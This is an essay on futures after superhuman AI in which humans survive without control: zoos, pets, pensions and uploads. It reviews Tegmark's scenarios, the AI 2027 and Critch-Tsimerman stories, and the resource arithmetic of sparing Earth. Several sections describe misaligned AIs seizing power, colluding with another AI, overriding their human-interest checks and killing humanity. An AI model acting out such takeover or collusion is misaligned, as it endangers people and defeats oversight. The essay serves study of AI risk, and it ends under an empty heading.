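# After human-level AI: futures between utopia, dystopia and extinction

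## Which futures are neither utopia, dystopia nor extinction?

Most writing about artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans describes a very good future, a tyranny or human extinction. A small literature in philosophy and AI safety covers other possible outcomes. In most of these, people survive but no longer run the world. An AI ignores them, keeps them, stores them or finds their presence useful.

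Suppose that an AI holds all power on Earth. Its factories and power stations cover most of the land. A few million people live in a protected area with clean air and adequate harvests, and the AI leaves their daily lives alone. They marry, quarrel, write books and elect mayors. But they cannot leave, and they could not stop the AI from moving the boundary.

A future in which an AI leaves a few million people alive doesn't fit any of the three categories. Humanity would not be extinct, although its population would have fallen by more than 99.9 per cent from eight billion. "Dystopia" suggests rulers who censor and exploit, and this AI may have no interest in what the inhabitants say or do. An ordinary afternoon there might be fairly close to utopia, but the word doesn't fit a situation in which everything people have depends on the goodwill or inattention of an AI they cannot influence.

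Public argument about AI leaves little room for such cases. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or of something comparably final), it classed 87 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. When optimistic conclusions were paired with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other outright, compared with 37 per cent of pairs about AI's effect on jobs. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and a neutral conclusion need not be a forecast of a middle outcome. But more careful work also blurs the line between extinction and other outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "extinction doctrine" for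 the view that AI will lead either to extinction or to permanent disempowerment, so the label alone is not enough to show whether an expert expects humanity to survive.

### The main terms

Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly everything, including planning and developing technology, though some experts use the term for any AI that surpasses the brightest individuals. An AI might not need to reach either level to seize power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans only at certain tasks that bring power, such as hacking, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them.

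The question is no longer remote. Amadori and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of tasks AI could complete on its own rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Several companies, including Meta, are openly trying to build superintelligence.

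Misaligned AI is AI whose aims seriously conflict with what its makers intended. The conflict has to be serious because, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, looser definitions would count an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea as misaligned, though nothing terrible follows from that.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power, unless it does so through deals with humans that it keeps. The exception for deals comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research. If humans traded away their power on good terms and the AI kept to those terms, the result might look much like the protected area, but it would not be a takeover.

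Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. An AI takeover is one way this could happen. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another, in which no AI plots against anyone. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that don't are outcompeted. Governments then draw their revenue from taxes on AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. People gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, because that influence depended largely on their participation being necessary.

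An upload is a digital copy of a person's brain, either running on a computer or merely stored, and nobody has made one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) writes in *Existential Risks* that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

### Goals and resources

What an AI with such power would do depends on its goals, and two claims recur in arguments about those goals. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Greater intelligence makes it better at losing but doesn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win, or to relieve poverty, even after it has learned what humans mean by "good".

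The thesis is only about what is possible in principle, a limit that Carlsmith also notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers. Some pairings of intelligence and goals may turn out to be far more common than others among the AIs that people build. We cannot infer from an AI's high intelligence whether it will be kind, cold or hostile.

The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful to an agent whatever its final goal. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales gives the examples of money and technologies that serve many purposes, such as computing and energy generation. Having more of these usually helps more, so an AI might have no natural point at which to stop acquiring them. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and an AI that wanted to build telescopes would both have a use for the land humans occupy and the energy they use. The survival of humans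 under a very powerful AI therefore needs an explanation.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals but denies that much follows from this. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that an AI will permanently disempower humanity, one must also show that it cares too little about the consequences to be deterred by them. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically. They proved that, in a simple model of an agent moving between states, most ways of shuffling the agent's values among the outcomes favour keeping options open over shutdown. Thorstad replies that such a count is a poor guide to what a trained system will want, just as a passer-by is not likely to rob an old lady at a crossing merely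 because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across.

That reply seems right, but it shows only that the argument has a gap, not that the danger is small. Thorstad also offers some reassuring evidence. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But a chatbot's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. However the larger dispute is resolved, the gap matters for futures like the protected area, because an AI with several goals could take over nearly everything and still leave something untouched.

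### Survival, control and the quality of life

Whether humans survive, who decides what happens, and how good life is are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Even whether people survive can depend on how death is defined. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without informed consent so that they become an extremely different person. It also counts uploading as death, unless the person agreed to it or would be content with it on reflection. By this standard, if an AI made five million people cheerful, they might all count as survivors or all count as dead, depending on how it did so.

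Bales distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment". People suffer domination when someone holds illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach's power to decide how the team trains is legitimate, because the team consents to it and the coach uses it for the team's benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the direction of civilisation. The inhabitants of the protected area have lost that influence completely, but they have suffered little or no incapacitation. Whether the AI dominates them depends on whether an unused power to interfere counts as domination. Some philosophers think it does, but Bales concentrates on cases where the AI uses that power.

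Humans who survive but lose control could live well or badly. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Absolute disempowerment could happen simply because AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

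| Do people survive? | Who decides? | How good is life? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Humanity | Very good | People direct superintelligence and share the benefits widely |
| Yes | A few humans | Bad | A world government uses AI surveillance to make its rule permanent |
| Yes | Humanity | Much as now | Technical progress stops for good |
| Yes | AI | Comfortable | The protected area |
| Yes | AI | Wretched | AI-run businesses price people out of food and housing |
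| Only as stored uploads | AI | No experience at all unless the AI runs them | An archive of scanned brains |
| No | AI | Nobody is left | Industry spreads over the Earth and makes it uninhabitable |

Utopia, dystopia and extinction are reasonable names for the top two rows and the bottom one. The rows between them have no settled names, although the physicist Max Tegmark, among others, has described several such futures. The table also simplifies the possibilities. Bostrom imagines an uploaded person who improves their own mind until they surpass everyone else and can stop others from doing the same. It is hard to say whether a human makes the decisions in that world. Nor does the word "comfortable" settle whether a pleasant but dependent life would be a good one.

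### Catastrophe without deaths

Many people who work on these risks would call the protected area an existential catastrophe, even if the AI had moved everyone there without a single death, because their definition of the term covers more than extinction. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and the second of these outcomes does not require anyone to die. For Bostrom, a life sentence in prison is among the worst things that can happen to a person, along with death and severe brain damage, because it also ends the chance of living the sort of life that the person hoped for. Permanent enslavement does the same to a people, and an existential catastrophe does it to humanity as a whole.

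A catastrophe must be permanent to count as existential. Bostrom considers a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years a horror but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from it. The same would presumably be true of a protected area that the AI dissolved after a century, returning the planet to its inhabitants.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, Ord's examples are a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The protected area does not fit that last description well, since life there is not terrible. It is a catastrophe on Ord's approach because of how it compares with what humanity could otherwise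 have had. A few million contented people are worth a good deal, but that may be a tiny fraction of the value of everything humans might have done with their cosmic resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

Not everyone accepts the comparison. Someone who thinks that additional happy people don't make a future better will see less of a loss in the unused galaxies. Another objection is that the AI, or whatever it builds, might be worth caring about. Ord allows "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents, so a civilisation of wise and happy machines could in theory fulfil humanity's potential even if humans were confined to a small part of it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and thinks that sharing power with AI may even be right, but he objects to getting there by accident, before people understand what they are giving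 up. He gives a 95 per cent probability that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he admits he has not thought very much about that figure.

Carlsmith raises a difficulty with the word "potential" that neither he nor Ord claims to resolve. If potential means the best future still open, then the protected area destroys none of it, because the AI could still return the Earth to the people there, and a splendid human future remains possible. If each future is instead weighted by its probability, the protected area is a catastrophe, because the AI will almost certainly never return it. But then any drop in expected value counts as a catastrophe, so astronomers would cause one by discovering that the universe is much smaller than they had thought.

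## Which such futures have people described?

The idea that machines might keep people as people keep animals is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter under the name "Cellarius" in the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the idea of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He treated them as a new kingdom of life that had grown from the lever and was improving far faster than animals ever had. He concluded that humans were building their own successors, and that man would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

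Butler expected the arrangement to be comfortable. Machines would have a practical reason to treat people well, since they needed humans to feed them, mend them and above all build more of them. He conceded that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. He argued that tame humans would probably be better off than wild ones, but then called on people to destroy every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this is a joke. He returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he gave the argument to a character who has written a treatise against machines. This character rejects domestication and complains that "many seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future".

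Butler mentioned horses and dogs together, but horses are a discouraging example for anyone who hopes that AI would keep humans. Farms in the United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Dogs fared much better, since most owners want them for company rather than labour. An AI that valued people as farmers valued horses would lose its reason to keep them once robots could do everything people did.

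### Pets and other animals

A century later, people who were building the machines used the same image. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported for *Life* magazine on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and the field that produced it. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of AI research, told him that if computers ever got control, humans might never get it back. "If we're lucky," Minsky added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

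Minsky and other researchers told Darrach that humans could reach that point without any machine being hostile. In their account, governments and companies gradually hand over the economy and national defence because computers run them better. Switching the computers off then becomes too dangerous, partly because a rival country would take advantage. Programmers can instruct a computer to check its decisions against human interests, but a computer that writes its own programs can write one that cancels the instruction. Computers that design better computers soon become too complicated for anyone to monitor. For Minsky, becoming pets was the hopeful case, because a computer might instead destroy the social order or humanity itself.

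Minsky may not have used these exact words about pets. In the same article he forecasts a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him on that. Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and credits a robot that understood about 100 words of English with a mind of its own. Still, the remark fits the rest of what Minsky says in the article about losing control.

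Some researchers did not mind the prospect. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in a 1987 interview with *Omni* magazine that he could imagine a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and that he was rooting for the machines. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, had similarly told Darrach that if people and machines came into conflict, his loyalty would go to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. Both men cared more about how far intelligence would go than about whether humans took it there, and neither was claiming that pets have good lives. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that even a kindly treated pet has a master.

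The comparison with dogs is also optimistic, because people treat many other animals worse. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, he suggested that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to "think of the different ways we relate to animals". He thought some of the cruder physical abuses of animals were unlikely to have a counterpart. He worried more that a superintelligence would still need minds of roughly human ability for lesser jobs inside its own systems. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that they would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993. None would be flesh and blood, but they might be the nearest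 thing to humans left.

Vinge saw one possible ground for hope in a rule he credited to the British mathematician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it. Cooperation ordinarily benefits both parties because each can return the other's favours, but a chicken cannot return ours. Vinge replied that if humans managed to follow the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The evidence would be modest, since it comes from one species and AI minds would have a quite different origin, and the way humans treat most farm animals weakens the case. An AI could also have a self-interested reason to treat humans well, whether or not it liked them, if it thought that it might some day meet something stronger than itself or that something stronger was already watching.

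### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve such futures and is the best-known attempt to compare them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found.

| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No single party; property rights keep the peace |
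| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | AI, openly |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads together |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Yes | Humans, except that the AI blocks any rival superintelligence |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | AI, in secret |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The humans who confine the AI |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AI, with human approval |
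| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | AI |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans without modern technology |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark compares the AI's motive to people's motives for keeping pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. He adds that people design zoos mainly to please visitors, so the humans should not expect the best life the AI could give them. But an AI with the same motive and the same total control could also keep people contented, because it found them more interesting to watch that way or less trouble. The zoo would then look much like the protected area described earlier.

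The protector god is an AI that knows and can do practically everything and aims to make people happy. It has concluded that people are happier when they feel in charge of their own destiny, so it intervenes only in ways that preserve this feeling, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark points out that the AI has to let some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would reveal its existence. Humanity is disempowered in this scenario, but nobody living in it could tell, and the AI could change its mind without telling them.

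In Tegmark's third case of this kind, the descendants scenario, humans die out but welcome their extinction. AIs replace humans and give them what Conn calls "a graceful exit", so that people see the AIs as worthy heirs, much as parents may be proud of a child who is cleverer than they are. Tegmark imagines families raising robot children while the number of human births falls, and the last generation living very well. Much of the idea comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and humans as their ageing parents in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Moravec expected taxes on fully automated companies to fund a comfortable retirement for people before they faded away.

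A pension of that kind would be more secure than the care a pet gets in one respect, because people would start out owning the companies and writing the tax laws and would not have to rely on affection. But they would have to keep writing the laws for as long as they wanted the money, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take that power away. The last humans' approval of humanity's exit also wouldn't show that it was good, because an AI could win that approval by raising robot children who charmed everybody, whether or not the robots had any experiences.

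None of the eight scenarios with superintelligence has an AI that simply ignores people. The libertarian utopia comes closest, since AIs and humans there mostly keep to their own business. Property law protects the humans, which raises the question of why superintelligences would respect property rights that the owners could not enforce. The list was never meant to be complete, and it shows where people end up more clearly than what keeps them there.

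### Comfort that ends

Scenarios from the last two years give dates and mechanisms instead of images. In several of them, people live well under AI for a time and then die out.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of building their successors. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and builds Agent-5, a system loyal to the AI that designed it and not to any human. Agent-5 privately reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. In 2029 the two propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both and look after everyone. Humans accept, but the treaty is actually a bargain between the AIs about how to divide the future.

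For some months, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and nearly everyone lacks a real job but receives a luxurious basic income. The public grows more trusting with each week that passes without treachery. The robot economy fills its special zones and much of the ocean. For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds people too much of an impediment. It spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then hunt down the survivors.

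Two details make it less clear that this ending counts as extinction. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival", and a footnote drily suggests that arguably only a few people died. By Redwood Research's definition of death, nearly all of them did, because nobody consented to the scanning. The rebuilt Earth also has bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like spaces all day, watching readouts of the AI's achievements and excitedly approving of them, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

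Those creatures are the most original part of the scenario, and the most troubling for anyone who hopes an AI will find humans interesting. Real humans are a poor source of steady approval because they get bored, change the subject and object to things. An AI that wants applause, company or an audience may do better to breed something that supplies it more reliably, as people did when they bred wolves into lapdogs. The popularity of lapdogs did little for wolves, and an AI's interest in humans would not guarantee a good outcome for the humans who exist now.

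The outcome has little to do with how many resources the AI would give up by sparing people. A note in *AI 2027* says that if the AI cared about Earth, it could leave the planet alone and get its materials from Mercury and the asteroids. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, and power stays with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. The notes compare the AIs in the first ending and the committee in the second to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a class Lewis feared would be able to make all later generations into whatever they pleased.

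Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify ways AI could lead to the killing of all or nearly all humans according to who, if anyone, intends the killing. In their example where AI intends it, a social media system works out that humans might switch it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who hands over the code of a far more general AI. Together the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and declare themselves a government. Between a few per cent and half of humanity accepts them, and the side with the AIs wins the war that follows.

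The survivors then live "pleasant and entertaining" lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, their rulers build enough robots to run an economy without people. Nobody notices, because no human still has the standing to investigate. Once the economy is complete, the AIs begin to harvest living matter, including humans, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based machines. Humans are killed in this scenario, whereas Moravec pictured them slowly dying out.

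In another of the paper's stories, nobody intends any harm. Robots win legal rights, join the workforce as persons and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Region by region, solar panels become a more profitable use of farmland than growing food. Humans protest, but they are a poor minority by then, and most of those who remain starve within a few years.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, so every story had to end in mass death. The endings are therefore not evidence that comfortable periods are usually short. The paper also leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so it does not cover Tegmark's descendants scenario. But the stories do show why people living through a comfortable period could not infer from their comfort that it would last. In both the war story and *AI 2027*, treating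 people well is useful to the AI while they can still cause trouble or do necessary work. During that time, an AI that meant to keep them for ever would treat them the same way as one that was only waiting for its last factory to be finished.

### A plan in place of a forecast

The newest detailed scenario is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. It recommends a future rather than predicting one. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to get ready.

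Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, describes how the plan ends. Around 2040, once people are very sure that their AIs are aligned, they hand the AIs what the plan calls the sovereignty layer of government, while humans keep running the policy layer. A president still makes the day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the missiles and refuses to obey if the president attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason. This is meant to remove the dangers that come from humans, such as war and the collapse of treaties.

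This is close to Tegmark's gatekeeper, with a longer list of things the AI forbids. It is not an AI takeover, because the AIs are aligned and people hand over the power deliberately. It is harder to say whether it is disempowerment. People would still be deciding their own future if they could lawfully take the missiles back. Otherwise they would have permanently given up part of their ability to decide it, though perhaps the part they need least.

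After that, superintelligences in *AI 2040* help to plan the settlement of space. Each person receives a share of the reachable universe, which one commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, estimates at about a ten-billionth. People may sell what they have, and there are rules against slavery and torture. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that some people end up buying the galaxies of others, which turns the wealth people happened to hold before advanced AI into a permanent class system. Its lowest class would be rich by the standards of 2026. The critic still ranks this future among the best 5 per cent of those to be expected, and would be grateful for it.

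Another worry in that discussion is about control within human society. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful to their religion forever. If more people did this to show their loyalty, whole communities might lock themselves into their present opinions for millions of years. Others reply that views rarely stay the same for more than a few centuries, and that letting people live as they like has worked better than most alternatives.

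### Why an AI would keep people

In *AI 2040* and the protector god scenario, people survive because the AI cares about them a great deal. Their survival is harder to explain in futures where it does not. How long they would be safe in those futures depends more on the AI's reason for keeping them than on whether they end up in a zoo, on a pension or in an archive. The futures described so far suggest five possible reasons, which the next five sections test one at a time.

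| The AI's reason | Nearest described future | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| None: it is indifferent, and people are not yet in its way | The three months in *AI 2027* when factories spread around human areas | The AI wants the land or the energy |
| Slight care | Minsky's pets; Moravec's pensioners, once they can no longer enforce their claims | Something the AI cares about more conflicts with it |
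| Interest, as in study, amusement or approval | The zookeeper; the bred creatures of *AI 2027* | The AI has learned enough, or makes a better substitute |
| Usefulness later | The stored brain scans in *AI 2027* | The AI decides that no use will ever arise |
| Outside pressure | A world in which Good's rule holds | The AI concludes that nobody stronger is watching |

"Slight care" means a motive strong enough to make an AI spend perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on humans, but not much more. The comparison to pets fits this category only loosely, because owners usually both like their dogs and enjoy having them around, while an AI might have only one of these attitudes toward humans. Outside pressure can come from any party that might reward or punish the AI for what it does with people. In one proposal, an AI copies humans and sells the copies to aliens.

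Butler's machines, and the rulers in Critch and Tsimerman's war story, do not fit any row, because they need human labour now. That need can be a powerful reason to keep people alive while it lasts, but a superintelligence with enough robots would not have it. It might still be unsure whether people, or records of them, could be worth something one day. The AI in *AI 2027* keeps brain scans for that reason but kills the people they came from, so such doubt may do little to protect people.

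## Would an AI that is indifferent to humans leave them alone?

An AI is indifferent to humans if it has no preference about whether they live or die. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concludes that the real risks of AI come from "indifference, not malevolence". Indifference can be safe. People are indifferent to most of the plankton in the sea, and this rarely harms the plankton. But people also drain marshes to build houses, which kills frogs they don't dislike. What happens to humans under an indifferent AI therefore depends on what it would gain by using the things they live on, and what it would lose by working around them.

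### Room for everyone

The case for optimism starts from how little of the universe people need. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Tipler (2015) points out that humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into. He sees no reason for the two to fight and expects the AIs to "leave the Earth, and never look back".

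Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratory developed some of the neural networks behind modern AI, has made a similar forecast for years. He predicts that AIs that set their own goals will want to build more and bigger AIs. They will go to outer space for the raw materials, he says in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because "our little tiny biosphere" holds almost none of the matter and energy.

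An AI with enormous projects might also have practical reasons to build away from the Earth. Air and water corrode machinery. Lifting a tonne of steel off the Earth takes far more energy than lifting it off an asteroid. Clouds and night interrupt solar power on the ground, while a panel in a suitable orbit works all the time. The Earth also has eight billion inhabitants who would fight for it, whereas Mercury is uninhabited.

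### The price in sunlight

Suppose the AI eventually surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and considers leaving a gap so that sunlight still reaches the Earth. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and lies at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. It therefore intercepts (*r*/2*d*)² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion, and the AI would give up that fraction of the sunlight it could collect.

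People need far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, 250,000 times as much. Feeding people takes more than 800 gigawatts, since crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them, and people also want houses and hospitals. But Ord estimates that humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts in total, which is only 3 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

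### Why delay costs more

An AI that planned to spread through the universe would lose much more from delay than from missing sunlight. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, about three galaxies a year move too far away for anything leaving Earth to ever reach them, even at the speed of light. Ord calls the part of the universe still within reach the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, and its volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or one part in 60 billion a month.

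Earth, by comparison, receives less than half a billionth of the light of a single star. The table below, derived from Ord's figures, gives the first two losses in starlight and the others in reachable space.

| What the AI gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, permanently | Less than 1 part in 10³⁰ |
| The whole solar system | At most 1 part in 10²¹ |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion |
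| One year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| One million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

Sparing people would delay the AI somewhat because its first factories would be on Earth. Suppose they run on fusion or on sunlight beamed down from orbit, start with as much power as humanity uses now, and keep doubling it. After ten doublings they would release about a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That alone would warm the planet by six or seven degrees Celsius, and a few more doublings would make it uninhabitable, even if the AI never attacked anyone. An AI that wanted people to live would have to stop growing on Earth before then and build the rest of its industry elsewhere. If its factories doubled once a month, each doubling it gave up would set it back by roughly a month.

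Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on AI takeover, guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By Ord's figures, even a year's delay would reduce what the AI could reach by only one part in five billion.

A patient AI might have no reason to hurry. Ord notes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of spacecraft, or the chance of launching them successfully, by just one part in 5 billion. An AI that reasoned this way could spend decades on design before sending anything to another galaxy, and protecting people in the meantime might not delay it any further.

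These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach, and delay would matter less. In some other models, the universe eventually tears itself apart, which would give an AI good reason to rush. Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would lose about the same proportion of them.

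### What exactly the AI would preserve

The resources an AI would give up also depend on what it keeps. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth, with its oceans and forests, would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the planet around them would take less. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or even less. Because galaxies are steadily moving out of reach, the AI would lose a billionth of its resources by delaying its expansion into space for five years, and a trillionth by delaying it for not quite two days.

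An AI with a weak motive to preserve people would be inclined to do so in the way that takes the fewest resources, which many people would not accept as survival.

### Impatience

All of this assumes that the AI values benefits in the distant future as much as benefits tomorrow. Suppose instead that it discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so that a benefit a year from now is worth 1/1.01 of the same benefit today. Postponing everything it wants by a month then loses 1 − 1.01^(−1/12) of the total value, or about one part in 1,200. That is some 50 million times the loss to an AI that doesn't discount. A motive just strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth of its resources would be far too weak to make it accept that loss.

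Much milder impatience would also matter. At a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces value by roughly one part in a million. Redwood Research suggests that very weak motives to protect people may fail once protecting them means giving up much more than that.

So only a patient AI would give up little by letting humans survive. Impatience also makes a takeover less attractive, because an impatient AI gains less from power that it could use only years later, and it has more reason to accept a deal with humans now. But this doesn't help people once an impatient AI has taken over.

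### Arnault's $77

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Nobody expects Arnault to give a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't notice the loss, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight merely because the amount is so small.

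Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one estimate, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Yudkowsky replies that his point is narrower, since Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on random things until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible ways to spend $77.

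A better objection is that humans already exist and only want to keep what they have, rather than receive a random gift. That may well persuade a person, but it persuades an AI only if the AI gives some weight to existing arrangements or to its own origins. One commenter imagines a future GPT-100 refusing to grant humans an Earth because every earlier GPT would then want one too.

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system has little bearing on whether an AI would spare humans. An AI that wanted humans to live could keep them all alive on 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the Sun would not need to be big. Nor would a big Sun give an AI a reason to spare humans if it didn't already want them to live. This seems right for an AI with no preference about whether humans live. If an AI cared slightly, though, the resources needed to keep humans alive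 would determine whether it cared enough to spare them, so the arithmetic is still useful.

### When killing people costs more than it gains

An AI with no motive to protect people would still leave them alone if the losses from getting rid of them outweighed the gains. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that this is quite likely. People fight hard against anything that tries to kill them, laws and institutions defend them, and other AIs might stop trusting one that had preyed on the weak. An AI could also get near-perfect substitutes for the atoms in human bodies elsewhere, so killing people might not be worthwhile even if it took little effort.

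This argument is serious if the AI is one power among several. It is weaker if the AI already holds effectively all power, because resistance would then do it little harm and it might have nobody left to impress. The argument is also based on the wrong gain, the value of people's atoms. In the example of the overheating planet, the AI gains a faster start for its industry, and people die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call something like this, in which the AI uses up the Earth in pursuit of some other end, the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

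People could also be a threat to an indifferent AI. Having built one superintelligence, they might build a second that could rival the first. The AI would have a reason to prevent that, either by watching people for as long as they exist or by removing them. Watching a few billion people may be easy for a superintelligence, so it might not choose to remove them, but even then it would not be leaving them alone.

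### Hot dogs and horses

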